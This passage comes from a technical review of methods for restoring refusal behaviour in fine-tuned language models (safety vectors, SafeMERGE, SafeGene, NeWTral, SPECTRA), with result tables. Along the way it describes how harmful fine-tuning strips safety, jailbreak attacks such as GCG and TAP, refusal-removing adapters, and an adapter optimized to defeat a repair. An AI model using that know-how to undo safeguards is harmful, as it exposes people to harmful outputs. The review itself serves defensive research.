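The derivation works best if the safety vector contains nothing that matters to the user's task. In the two-weight example, suppose training the unsafe copy also changed the first weight, so the vector is (−2, 4). Adding it at γ = 0.5 turns (5, 3) into (4, 5), which restores safety but removes a third of the new skill. At γ = 1, the result is (3, 7), and two-thirds of the skill is gone.

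In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for weight directions that affected only safety, in five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tested the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed each weight matrix most. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers. About the same share of the weight change lay in these directions in both cases. Keeping only that share both taught the models more mathematics and made them more harmful than keeping an equal share in random directions. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

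They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and tried to filter out the harm by removing parts of the weight change. For Qwen2.5-3B, the unfiltered training raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and a harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. One filtered version scored 65% and 1.69, keeping about a third of the accuracy gain and two-fifths of the harmfulness increase. The other settings gave similar trade-offs.

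A third comparison is more directly relevant to RESTA, whose safety vector is a harmful fine-tuning change with its sign reversed. Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. In the aligned models, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematics fine-tuning, and less with the reverse of the alignment change. If harmful and useful training rely on many of the same directions, subtracting the harmful change may well damage the useful one. This damage isn't certain, because two changes can use the same directions in different patterns, and the study did not test adding a safety vector. Still, the results make RESTA's clean split hard to accept as a literal description of the weights. The question was still open in late 2026, when *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cited this kind of overlap as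 a reason to reorganize the weights before fine-tuning instead of selecting safety components afterwards.

### LSSF: keeping part of the vector

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, accept that the full safety vector also suppresses general ability, but think that the harmful part can be removed. For each weight matrix W, they run the safe model on 128 harmful requests with refusals as answers, and collect the matrix's outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, then gives the directions in which these outputs vary most. LSSF keeps only the part of the safety vector that writes into those directions:

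θ_repaired = θ_tuned + αPδ_safe

P is the matrix that projects onto the chosen directions, and α is a strength. The number of directions differs between matrices. LSSF computes −p log p for each direction, where p is its share of the total variation, and adds directions until the sum of these values passes a set fraction of the total for all directions. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for instance, the first direction contributes 31% of the sum and the first two contribute 71%, so this rule keeps more of the minor directions than a cut-off on variation would.

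Adding a full safety vector can damage a model's other abilities, and the clearest evidence comes from a test without user fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training against jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%. But its score fell from 68.3 to 20.0 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 81.7 to 35.0 on following precise instructions. Adding only the LSSF part of that weight change to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate, with scores of 68.5 on reasoning and 81.9 on following instructions.

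They also compared the two methods on fine-tuned models, after training on 50,000 task examples mixed with harmful ones. For Llama 3.1, the table gives the task score followed by the range of refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests:

| Task | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic (LoRA) | 86%; 4–49% | 69%; 51–91% | 85%; 100% |
| Sorting Yahoo questions by topic (LoRA) | 63%; 4–49% | 25%; 33–86% | 64%; 99–100% |
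| Answering medical questions (full) | 0.53; 11–49% | 0.27; 91–99% | 0.50; 99% |

The medical score measures overlap with reference answers and runs from 0 to 1. RESTA did much better on Qwen2.5-7B, where news accuracy was 92% and refusal rates were between 92% and 99%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RESTA because Zhou and colleagues ran it with γ = 1, twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend, and don't report a lower setting. But excess strength doesn't fully explain the Yahoo result, which looks more like general damage to the model. A model pushed too far towards safety should refuse nearly everything harmful, yet this one refused only 33% of AdvBench and also failed at its task.

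LSSF's results show that much of a safety vector can be removed without any loss of refusals. They don't show that the remaining part serves only safety, although Zhou and colleagues conclude this when they describe the safety directions as isolated from general ability. Their mathematical argument assumes that the directions that vary most on harmful prompts are the ones that matter for refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues chose their directions from weight changes rather than outputs, so both findings can be right.

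### SafeMERGE: repairing only some layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, leave most of a fine-tuned adapter alone and change only the layers that fail a test. For each layer they take the difference V between the weights of the chat model and its pretrained version. They project the user's LoRA update ΔW onto the directions in V and measure the cosine between the update and its projection:

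ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

‖V‖ is the overall size of V. A low ρ means that the update lies mostly outside the directions of alignment training. If ρ falls below a threshold of about 0.7, SafeMERGE replaces the layer's update with a blend:

ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

ΔW_safe comes from a second adapter, which Djuhera and colleagues trained once per model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Setting α = 0.8 scales the user's update in that layer to four-fifths of its original size. The method changed 28 of 64 adapted matrices in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

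Djuhera and colleagues rebuilt RESTA as a baseline. The table gives task accuracy followed by the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests:

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, biomedical questions | 55.2%; 5.0% | 72.6%; 12.5% | 57.1%; 5.8% | 72.2%; 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 73.8%; 11.3% | 78.2%; 28.3% | 74.2%; 11.9% | 78.5%; 8.8% |
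| Qwen2, mathematics | 58.4%; 18.2% | 70.1%; 25.3% | 60.7%; 18.8% | 72.9%; 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 54.6%; 14.2% | 77.0%; 22.1% | 56.3%; 18.3% | 78.4%; 10.1% |

The RESTA models are close to the models before fine-tuning on both measures, as if the merge had mostly undone the user's training. Bhardwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found only a small loss in task performance. The original harmful data was unavailable, so Djuhera and colleagues built the vector from other data. They also tried DARE settings that keep only 10% to 50% of the entries, while the original kept 70%. DARE made their RESTA models safer but worse at the task, while plain addition preserved task performance but left the models much more harmful. RESTA evidently depends on details that aren't in its simple formula.

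SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the new skill in every row and also on three telecommunications datasets. Part of its safety advantage comes from its safe adapter rather than its choice of layers. The adapter adds new safety training, which explains how Llama 3.1 could end up safer than it was before fine-tuning, whereas RESTA's vector only reverses a harmful change. On the biomedical task, however, Llama 2 gave fewer harmful answers with RESTA than with SafeMERGE.

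The choice of layers matters. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far the weights had moved, instead of by direction, Llama 3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1% and its harmful rate was 17.4%. But the cosine test may not identify the layers where safety was lost, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates lie in the alignment directions to about the same extent. Repairing an equal number of randomly chosen layers would be a useful control.

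### One strength for many fine-tuned models

The main practical objection to RESTA is that it is unstable. It adds the same vector at the same strength to every model, but users' training does different amounts of damage. In the two-weight example, a second user whose training had λ = 1 would end up with (5, 1). Fully restoring that model requires γ = 1, which is too much for the first user's model, while γ = 0.5 restores only half of what the second model lost.

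Seth and colleagues tested plain vector addition on four of their damaged models, using a vector from extra preference training rather than from an unsafe copy. Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Training it on mathematics, law or code lowered this to 77.5%, 51.9% and 51.1% respectively, and adding the vector raised these rates to 96.7%, 72.8% and 71.1%. The gain was about 20 points each time, although training had lowered refusals by as little as 3 points and as much as 29. The mathematics model therefore ended above the original rate, and the law and code models ended below it. The most damaged of the four was Llama-3.2-3B trained on code. The vector raised its refusals from 13.6% to 68.0%, about 10 points below its original rate. Each figure comes from a single run.

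The problem is more severe under deliberate attacks. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on three harmful datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 99% on the first dataset and from 10% to 15% on the second, but lowered it from 11% to 8% on the third. The datasets also differ in content, so size may not fully explain these results. Li and colleagues' own method, a single LoRA patch trained against a series of increasingly damaged copies of the model, gave 100% safe answers in all three cases. However, they designed it for this kind of attack, while Bhardwaj and colleagues designed RESTA for users with harmless data.

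LSSF and SafeMERGE each address part of the objection. LSSF removes the components that harm general ability, so an operator can choose a high strength with less loss of that ability. In one test on a deliberately under-repaired model, raising the weight on the kept directions above 2.5 brought safety close to the original level with only a slight loss on the task. An operator can then set the strength for the worst case, but Zhou and colleagues report no over-refusal test, so it is unclear whether mildly damaged models would become too cautious. SafeMERGE instead adjusts the extent of the repair, changing more layers in models where more layers fail. Its best thresholds stayed between 0.65 and 0.75 across the four models, and tuning on a separate part of the data gave nearly the same value for Llama 3.1.

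Both methods use one fixed safety vector or adapter per model. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) reports that different adapters need nearly perpendicular corrections. If so, no single direction could repair them all, at any strength. SafeGene, whose paper also compares it with SafeMERGE, is another attempt to serve many fine-tuned models.

### A repair within one lineage

All these experiments add the safety module after the user's training, so they test re-attachment. None tests whether the restored safety lasts through further fine-tuning.

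RESTA's safety vector, the unsafe copy that produced it and the fine-tuned model that receives it all descend from the same Llama-2-7B-Chat weights, so a mismatch in shape or neuron order is very unlikely. LSSF and SafeMERGE work on several models, but they build a new vector or adapter for each one.

We can infer little from RESTA's success about whether a safety vector would still work on a new version of the base model. Bhardwaj and colleagues list transfer between language models among their open questions, and later experiments moved task vectors between successive versions of a model. An operator who has the new model's weights may not need to transfer the old vector, because making a new one takes only about 100 examples and a short training run.

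## SafeGene and NeWTral: safety repair for many fine-tuned models

An operator who maintains dozens of fine-tuned models would rather not tune a separate safety repair for each one. Two methods from 2026 do most of the repair work once per base model. SafeGene stores one safety adapter and readjusts only its strength in each layer for each fine-tuned model. NeWTral stores a trained network that converts an unsafe adapter's weights into safer ones.

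### Building and refitting a SafeGene adapter

The method in *SafeGene* starts from a safety-trained chat model and a damaged copy of it, which the researchers make by fine-tuning on 320 harmful examples. They freeze the copy, add a LoRA adapter to the query and value matrices in every layer, and train the adapter until the copy behaves like the original again. The training loss is

loss = E_safe + D + 0.5 × E_benign

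E_safe is the error in reproducing safe answers to harmful prompts, and D is the difference between the copy's word probabilities and the original's. E_benign is the error on ordinary prompts, which penalizes corrections that spoil ordinary answers. SafeGene trains directly for safe behaviour, whereas RESTA's vector contains every difference between two models.

The second step discards some layers of the adapter. For each layer, the researchers measure the average length of the activation vectors on harmful prompts (μ_h) and on benign prompts (μ_b), and compute a score:

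c = max(0, μ_h − γμ_b)

The constant γ sets how much activity on benign prompts counts against a layer. With γ = 1, a layer that averages 52 on harmful prompts and 50 on benign ones scores 2, and a layer that averages 49 and 50 scores 0. SafeGene keeps the 70% of layers with the highest scores, which is about 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen layers gave a higher attack success rate (ASR). The score is crude because it ignores direction. A layer could separate harmful from benign prompts well along a refusal direction and still score 0 because the vectors for both kinds of prompt have equal lengths.

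The last step fits the adapter to a model that a user has already fine-tuned. In each remaining layer ℓ, the model receives the update

ΔW_ℓ = α_ℓB_ℓA_ℓ

The matrices B_ℓ and A_ℓ stay frozen during refitting, and only α_ℓ changes, so refitting can strengthen or weaken a layer's correction but can't give it a new direction. Each α_ℓ starts at 1 and is adjusted in a short training run on 64 harmful examples and 64 from the user's task. At SafeGene's rank of 64, the adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 524,288 numbers, so refitting only one coefficient per layer takes little compute. Two penalties, 0.1(α_ℓ − 1)² and 0.01|α_ℓ|, discourage large changes. On their own, they would settle each coefficient at 0.95.

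### Results on five models

The researchers built one adapter for each of five chat models and reused it on four fine-tuned versions of that model. Each version had trained on 9,000 examples of one task: sorting news, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or answering yes-or-no questions. Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained to flag harmful answers, judged the responses to three sets of harmful prompts. Averaged over the tasks and prompt sets, the ASRs were:

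| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| All five | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Average task accuracy barely moved, from 90.06% to 90.12%.

SafeGene lowered the ASR by 21.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and by only 4.4 on Llama-3-8B, but fine-tuning had raised Llama's ASR by just 3.5 points, so SafeGene reversed all of the damage. On Qwen3-1.7B it lowered the ASR by 9.3 points, which was only 70% of the damage. Fine-tuning had done almost no damage to GLM-4-9B, yet that model still ended at about half its original ASR. The adapter therefore adds safety as well as restoring it, so it's important to know whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

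The original ASRs are surprisingly high for chat models. On BeaverTails, one of the three sets, *SafeGene* reports 40.7% for its Llama-3-8B. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge on prompts from that set and reports 4.0% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, *SafeGene* reports 33.5% and *HyperSafe* 0.2%. Differences in prompt formatting might explain part of this gap. Whatever the cause, only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.

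A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash, flagged far fewer answers. Out of 2,400 answers from each version of Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 56 (2.3%) before fine-tuning, 80 (3.3%) after it and 11 (0.5%) with SafeGene, while Beaver-dam's rates were all above 30%. Qwen3.5-Flash was given the answers without the questions, so it could miss a harmful "yes". Both judges rated the fine-tuned model safer with SafeGene. Beaver-dam's rate returned roughly to its level before fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5-Flash's fell well below it.

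### Comparison with Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and SaLoRA

The paper compares SafeGene with SafeMERGE, which blends a safe adapter into selected layers, and with two methods that constrain the user's own adapter. In the first of these, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the cosine test that SafeMERGE later adopted. In layers that fail the test, they replace the user's update ΔW with its projection onto V, the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's:

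ΔW → V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀΔW

In practice they use the matrix VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes about 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2 and did slightly better in their tests. The method needs no data or training, but it needs both versions of the model. It also relies on the directions in V being specific to safety, which the results of Ponkshe and colleagues make doubtful.

The other method, from Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, acts during fine-tuning. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and find the main directions U in each matrix's outputs. They then train the user's adapter behind a fixed filter:

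W′ = W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

The filter removes any adapter output along U so that the signals behind a refusal don't change. Because the filter has to be present during training, SaLoRA can't repair a finished model without repeating the fine-tuning.

The table shows ASRs on two of the prompt sets, averaged over the four tasks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47.5% | 54.8% |
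| Safe LoRA | 40.6% | 52.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 37.8% | 42.0% |
| SaLoRA | 36.8% | 46.4% |
| SafeGene | 33.8% | 32.0% |

The SaLoRA figure for the smaller model is the average of the paper's four task results. The paper's summary row lists 41.2%, which doesn't match those results. On the larger model, all the methods' average accuracies were within half a point of each other, so SafeGene's only advantage there is in safety.

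That advantage is clear in this test but may not hold elsewhere. The researchers ran the competing methods at their default settings, whereas Djuhera and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 when they tested Safe LoRA. Rankings also change with the model. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on instructions that included 5% unsafe examples. On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe LoRA left an ASR of 62.1%, slightly worse than no repair (60.6%), while SaLoRA left 40.6%. On Gemma-3-4B the order reversed: Safe LoRA left 4.0% and SaLoRA 54.6%. Their own method, which shrinks the parts of an adapter that lie outside the alignment directions, left less than 2% on both models. Seth and colleagues observe that researchers typically test a repair on their own damaged models with their own judge, which makes published scores hard to compare.

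### How much the refitting contributes

Refitting the adapter's strength for each model is SafeGene's distinctive feature, but it accounts for little of the method's success. When the researchers fixed every coefficient at 1 on Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR on BeaverTails was only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than with refitting. Averaged over the four tasks, the ASR was 49.6% after fine-tuning, about 36% with the adapter at fixed strength and 34.6% with refitted coefficients. Refitting therefore contributed about a tenth of the reduction, and it raised task accuracy by half a point. Even at fixed strength, the adapter had a lower ASR on BeaverTails than SafeMERGE (40.7%) and SaLoRA (39.2%).

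This is good evidence for re-attachment, since the same frozen adapter worked on four models it was never fitted to. It also seems to conflict with the main objection to RESTA, that one strength can't suit models with different amounts of damage. The four models had ASRs between 43.4% and 56.4% after fine-tuning, and the unadjusted adapter lowered them all to between 35.3% and 36.5%. Seth and colleagues' fixed vector, by contrast, left their models at different levels of safety.

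The judge may partly explain the similar end points. If Beaver-dam flags about a third of this model's answers even when they are harmless, no repair could push the measured rate much lower, and models with different remaining damage would look alike. The second judge's count of 11 harmful answers in 2,400 makes this plausible. The four tasks were also similar, since each teaches a model to give short labels or yes-or-no answers. Refitting might matter more if the collection included models trained on code, which did far more damage than other data in some of Seth and colleagues' tests.

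### Reuse within one model, and the cost in refusals

*SafeGene* reused each adapter only on fine-tuned versions of the exact model it came from, although it describes the adapter as reusable within an "architecture-compatible model family". Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, usually considered one family, each needed their own adapter. The tests used single text prompts, without longer conversations or tools. Each test model went through only one round of fine-tuning, but the paper presents SafeGene as a tool for models that users update repeatedly.

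A larger gap is that the paper reports no over-refusal test, although it recommends checking for over-refusal before deployment.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tests a similar design and does include that check. Han and Takahashi extract a safety direction once from a chat model's activations, convert it into a rank-one weight patch without any training, and attach the patch to other people's public fine-tunes. They score harmful answers, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability separately. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B or closely related to it scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model, and the patch raised safety by about 8.5 points with little change in over-refusal or general ability. The average gap was only about 3 points when excluding one of the eight, the pretrained model, which never had the chat model's safety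 training.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B were less favourable. Its public fine-tunes had not become less safe on average. Their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests, which a patch that increases refusals can't be expected to fix. The patch still raised the average of the four scores, but the gains in safety came with larger increases in over-refusal and larger losses in general ability. An operator should therefore find out what is wrong with a fine-tuned model before attaching a stored safety module.

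### Adapters for models that never refused

NeWTral, short for Neural Weight Translation, is for someone who downloads a finished medical or legal LoRA adapter and has neither its training data nor any safety data. *You Snooze, You Lose* tests it on seven pretrained models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each of eight professional domains, the researchers trained adapters on about ten sets of expert questions. They also trained a safe twin of each adapter on the same questions mixed with safety examples. Models had an average ASR of 69.8% with the ordinary adapters and 1.4% with the safe twins.

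These base models had no safety training, so the adapters had no refusals to weaken, and the 69.8% should not be read as damage from fine-tuning. Unlike in RESTA's derivation, the starting model was already unsafe, so returning to it would not make the model safe.

Anchoring an adapter to its base model fails for the same reason. The researchers tried a method that penalizes the adapted model during training when its word probabilities differ from the base model's. If the base model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, the penalty is smallest when the adapted model also complies 90% of the time. The ASR was 71.2% with the penalty and 71.4% without it. NeWTral therefore aims for the safe twin, the adapter that the original adapter's publisher could have made by including safety data. In the paper, restoring safety means closing the distance to that twin.

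### Translating an adapter

NeWTral learns from pairs of unsafe and safe adapters. It treats the two small matrices of a LoRA adapter separately, flattens each into a list of numbers, and passes it through a network trained for matrices of that shape. For an unsafe adapter BA, the repaired update is

ΔW = T(B)T(A)

where T is the translation. The user needs no data and does no training. In the paper's timing on Qwen2.5-7B, translating an adapter took 565 seconds, against 1,033 for training one with a safety term in its loss.

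Two kinds of network do the translating. The cautious one learns to move the unsafe weights towards the safe ones in many small steps, and it preserves nearly all of the domain knowledge. The aggressive one jumps straight to its estimate of the safe weights. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each matrix, such as its average, spread and position in the model, and chooses a blend:

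W_repaired = (1 − g)W_cautious + gW_aggressive

The router's training loss is the blend's squared distance from the safe twin plus its squared distance from the cautious output. The best g is therefore half the value that would bring the blend closest to the twin. If the aggressive output matched the twin exactly, the best g would be 0.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average g for different kinds of matrices ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, and g was higher where the unsafe and safe weights differed more (a correlation of 0.85).

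The aggressive network produced nearly the same adapter for medicine as for law. Adapters for different domains normally have little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 between unsafe adapters and 0.09 between safe ones, but after the aggressive translation the average was 0.91. Used alone, the aggressive network lowered accuracy on expert questions by an average of 23 points. The blend lowered it by 3.7 points, close to the 2.8-point drop for the safe twins.

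An output that hardly depends on the input is almost a fixed safety module. In that sense, NeWTral resembles SafeMERGE, which blends the user's update with a fixed safe adapter. But NeWTral also edits the user's update and chooses the proportions of the blend separately for each matrix.

### Whether one correction could suit every adapter

The case for a translator instead of a stored vector rests on how much the needed corrections differ. For each domain on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers computed

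Δ = ΔW_safe − ΔW_unsafe

where each ΔW is an adapter's full update. The average cosine between the Δs of different domains was 0.028. From this they conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe.

The measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart had a cosine similarity of only 0.207, even though they were trained on the same expert questions, so they differ in much more than safety. Each Δ therefore includes a large part of the unsafe adapter with its sign reversed, and unsafe adapters from different domains are already nearly perpendicular.

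An adapter can also become safer without moving straight toward its safe twin. The cautious network moved adapters at a cosine of just 0.10 to Δ, but it still cut the ASR on Gemma-2-9B from 63.0% to 11.9%, as scored by one judge. SafeGene's success at fixed strength is further evidence that one correction can serve several fine-tuned models. However, those models came from chat models that had already learned to refuse, whereas NeWTral has to add refusals that never existed. A stored adapter may be enough to restore refusals but not to add them.

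### How far NeWTral restored safety

The main test used two adapters per domain that the translator had not seen in training. The ASRs below are averages over three automated judges:

| Base model | Unsafe adapter | After NeWTral | Safe twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 7.4% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
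| Gemma-2-27B | 68.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.3% | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6% | 22.9% | 1.4% |

The overall average fell from 69.8% to about 13%, closing 83% of the distance to the safe twins. The paper's higher figure of 87.8% comes from a comparison on the four smallest models. The two largest models still gave the most harmful answers after repair. The repaired models properly answered ordinary questions about as often as before (80% of the time), so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. However, this check used general benign questions, and harmless questions that sound alarming would be a harder test.

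The translator also works outside the domains it was trained on. Leaving a domain out of its training raised the attack success rate on that domain by 0.7 to 6.7 points on four models, according to one judge. Jailbreaks weaken the repair more. After the repair, an attack that automatically searches for a successful wording got harmful answers to 27.9% of its prompts, down from 71.8% before it.

In the paper's comparison, the competing repairs all left a much higher ASR than NeWTral did. Safe LoRA left an ASR of 53.7%. CSULoRA, which had left less than 2% in its developers' tests, only reduced the ASR from 54.1% to 43.6%, and SaLoRA did not reduce it at all. The comparison favours NeWTral because its translator was trained on dozens of safe adapters in the same eight domains, while the others estimate safety from one pair of models.

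Adapters from the internet are a fairer test, and the results were weaker. The researchers downloaded 14, including some built to remove refusals. The share of 1,000 misuse prompts that drew coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, one by 47 points, and two got worse, by 4 and 6 points. In those two, many matrices were left untranslated because the translator accepts only the matrix shapes it trained on, including a LoRA rank of 32. Rewriting one rank-64 adapter at rank 32 allowed the translator to work on it, and harmful answers fell by 20 points.

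NeWTral offers no protection against a publisher who has a copy of the translator. The researchers optimized one adapter so that translation would return it to its unsafe state. After translation, the adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without this optimization.

### A portable method is not a portable module

NeWTral reports results on four model families, but the researchers trained a new translator for each base model, so the results don't show that one translator works across families. The paper gives matrix shapes as the reason for training separate translators, but shapes are only part of it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have layers of the same dimensions, so a translator for one would accept the other's adapters without an error. But the two models were trained separately, so their weights use different coordinates, and a translator trained on Llama's adapters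 has learned only which changes produce refusals in Llama's coordinates.

SafeGene and NeWTral are portable methods, meaning that their recipes work again on another model. The modules they produce are not portable, because each module's stored parameters work only for the fine-tuned versions or adapters of one base model.

HyperSafe follows the same pattern with a different kind of module. Aliev and colleagues train a generator once per base model. The generator takes a fine-tuned model's activations on 50 ordinary prompts and outputs the weights of a small side network, which determines whether the model refuses each request. These side networks cut average ASRs from 19–31% to below 1% on 12 fine-tuned versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B that the generator had not trained on. A side network made for a LoRA-tuned model also worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned model for the same task.

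The practical difference between the designs is what an operator has to rebuild for a new base model:

| Design | What many fine-tuned models share | What a new base model requires |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGene | One adapter, with new strengths for each model | A damaged copy, 3,000 safety examples and a new adapter |
| Safety Direction Adapter | One rank-one patch | A new direction, with no training |
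| HyperSafe | One generator, which makes a side network for each model | 18 fine-tuned models, a trained side network for each, and a new generator |
| NeWTral | One translator, which makes a correction for each adapter | About 64 pairs of adapters and a new translator |

Extracting a new direction takes so little compute that it hardly matters whether the old patch would survive a change of base model. Surviving that change matters a great deal for NeWTral, because the translator's publisher must train well over a hundred adapters before training the translator itself.

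## Refusal directions and steering vectors after fine-tuning

An operator can easily compute a new refusal direction for a fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuning may already have weakened the refusals used to compute it, so the new direction may describe refusal less well than the old one did. An operator can also write a steering edit into the weights before fine-tuning, but the edit then has to survive the training.

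### Steering that depends on the prompt

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA (Spectral Refusal Alignment), a method that writes a chat model's refusal direction r₁ into the weights of a fine-tuned descendant without training. It edits at most two matrices in one layer, the ones through which attention and the MLP write into the residual stream.

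For each matrix W, they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and collect W's outputs. As in LSSF, singular value decomposition gives the main directions of these outputs, and a matrix Π projects onto them. The product W̃ = ΠW is then the part of W that is most active on harmful prompts. The edit is

W′ = W + αr₁r₁ᵀW̃

where α sets the strength. It is a rank-one edit, because everything it adds to the output lies along the single direction r₁.

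To see why this acts as steering, take an input x, for which the unedited matrix outputs h = Wx. The edited matrix outputs

h′ = Wx + αr₁r₁ᵀΠWx = h + βr₁, with β = αr₁ᵀΠh

An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount of r₁ to every prompt. Here the amount is β, which depends on how much of the output lies in the directions typical of harmful prompts and also points along r₁.

Suppose the output has two coordinates, harmful prompts vary only in the second, and r₁ = (0.6, 0.8). Π then sets the first coordinate to zero. With α = 0.5, a harmful prompt that produces (0, 10) has β = 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the output becomes (2.4, 13.2). A harmless prompt that produces (10, 0) has β = 0, so its output doesn't change. Without Π, β would be 3 and that output would become (11.8, 2.4).

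Real models separate the two kinds of prompt less cleanly. For the Llama models, Chhabra and colleagues kept 2,096 or 3,096 of the 4,096 possible directions, so Π leaves much of a harmless output in place. The amount β can also be negative, which makes the edit push the output away from refusal. Like other scaling edits, SPECTRA can't restore a signal that has vanished.

The values of α are small, at 0.03 to 0.1 for Llama and 0.01 for Gemma, where the edit touched only the attention matrix. They may understate the change, because the formula as written does not normalize r₁, so the effective strength is α times the squared length of r₁.

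### Medical, legal and financial models

The tests used public fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. GCG is an automated attack that uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. GPTFuzz and TAP instead have another model rewrite the request, and a fourth attack changes how the model samples its words. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent before and after the edit:

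| Fine-tuned model | GCG | Changed sampling | GPTFuzz | TAP | Harmful requests from the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31 → 6 | 18.4 → 9.6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 29.6 → 23.2 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 29 → 29 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36 → 0 | 9.4 → 5.6 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
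| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 49.2 → 16.0 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The old direction clearly still works on both Gemma models and on the medical Llama. Domain safety improved even though the method uses no domain data. On the legal and financial Llamas, however, GCG attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time. The financial Llama didn't improve on two attacks, and its domain safety improvement was only two fewer harmful answers out of 142.

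Even before the edit, the Llama models answered none of the 100 plain harmful requests, so their weakness appeared only under attack or on domain questions. Chhabra and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with its edited version but not with the original chat model, so their figures measure how much the edit improved safety but not what share of the lost safety it restored.

The edit had few side effects. The medical models' scores on two medical exams did not change, and the other models' scores on tests of their own domains changed by at most 3.3 points. The financial Gemma, whose safety improved the most, also lost the most general ability. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 86% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 80.5% to 77% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of TAP jailbreak attacks against it also rose slightly, from 8% to 10%.

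Over-refusal barely changed. On 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, false refusals rose by 1.3 percentage points for the financial Gemma and changed by between −0.8 and +0.3 points for the other four models. Adding a steering vector at run time raised them by an average of 94 points in the same test, and SafeMERGE raised them by 15. But everyday instructions are an easy test of over-refusal, and the comparison omits how much each rival method improved safety.

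SPECTRA reuses only the direction. The projection Π comes from the fine-tuned model, and finding the layer to edit requires a new search in that model. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned α and the number of directions in Π separately for each model, so even with SPECTRA, one fixed strength may not suit every fine-tuned model.

### The old direction in the new layer

That search also gives the operator the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, r₂, without extra work. Chhabra and colleagues compared how well the two directions work on the medical Llama, using a simpler edit that omits Π and scales the full component of W's output along the direction.

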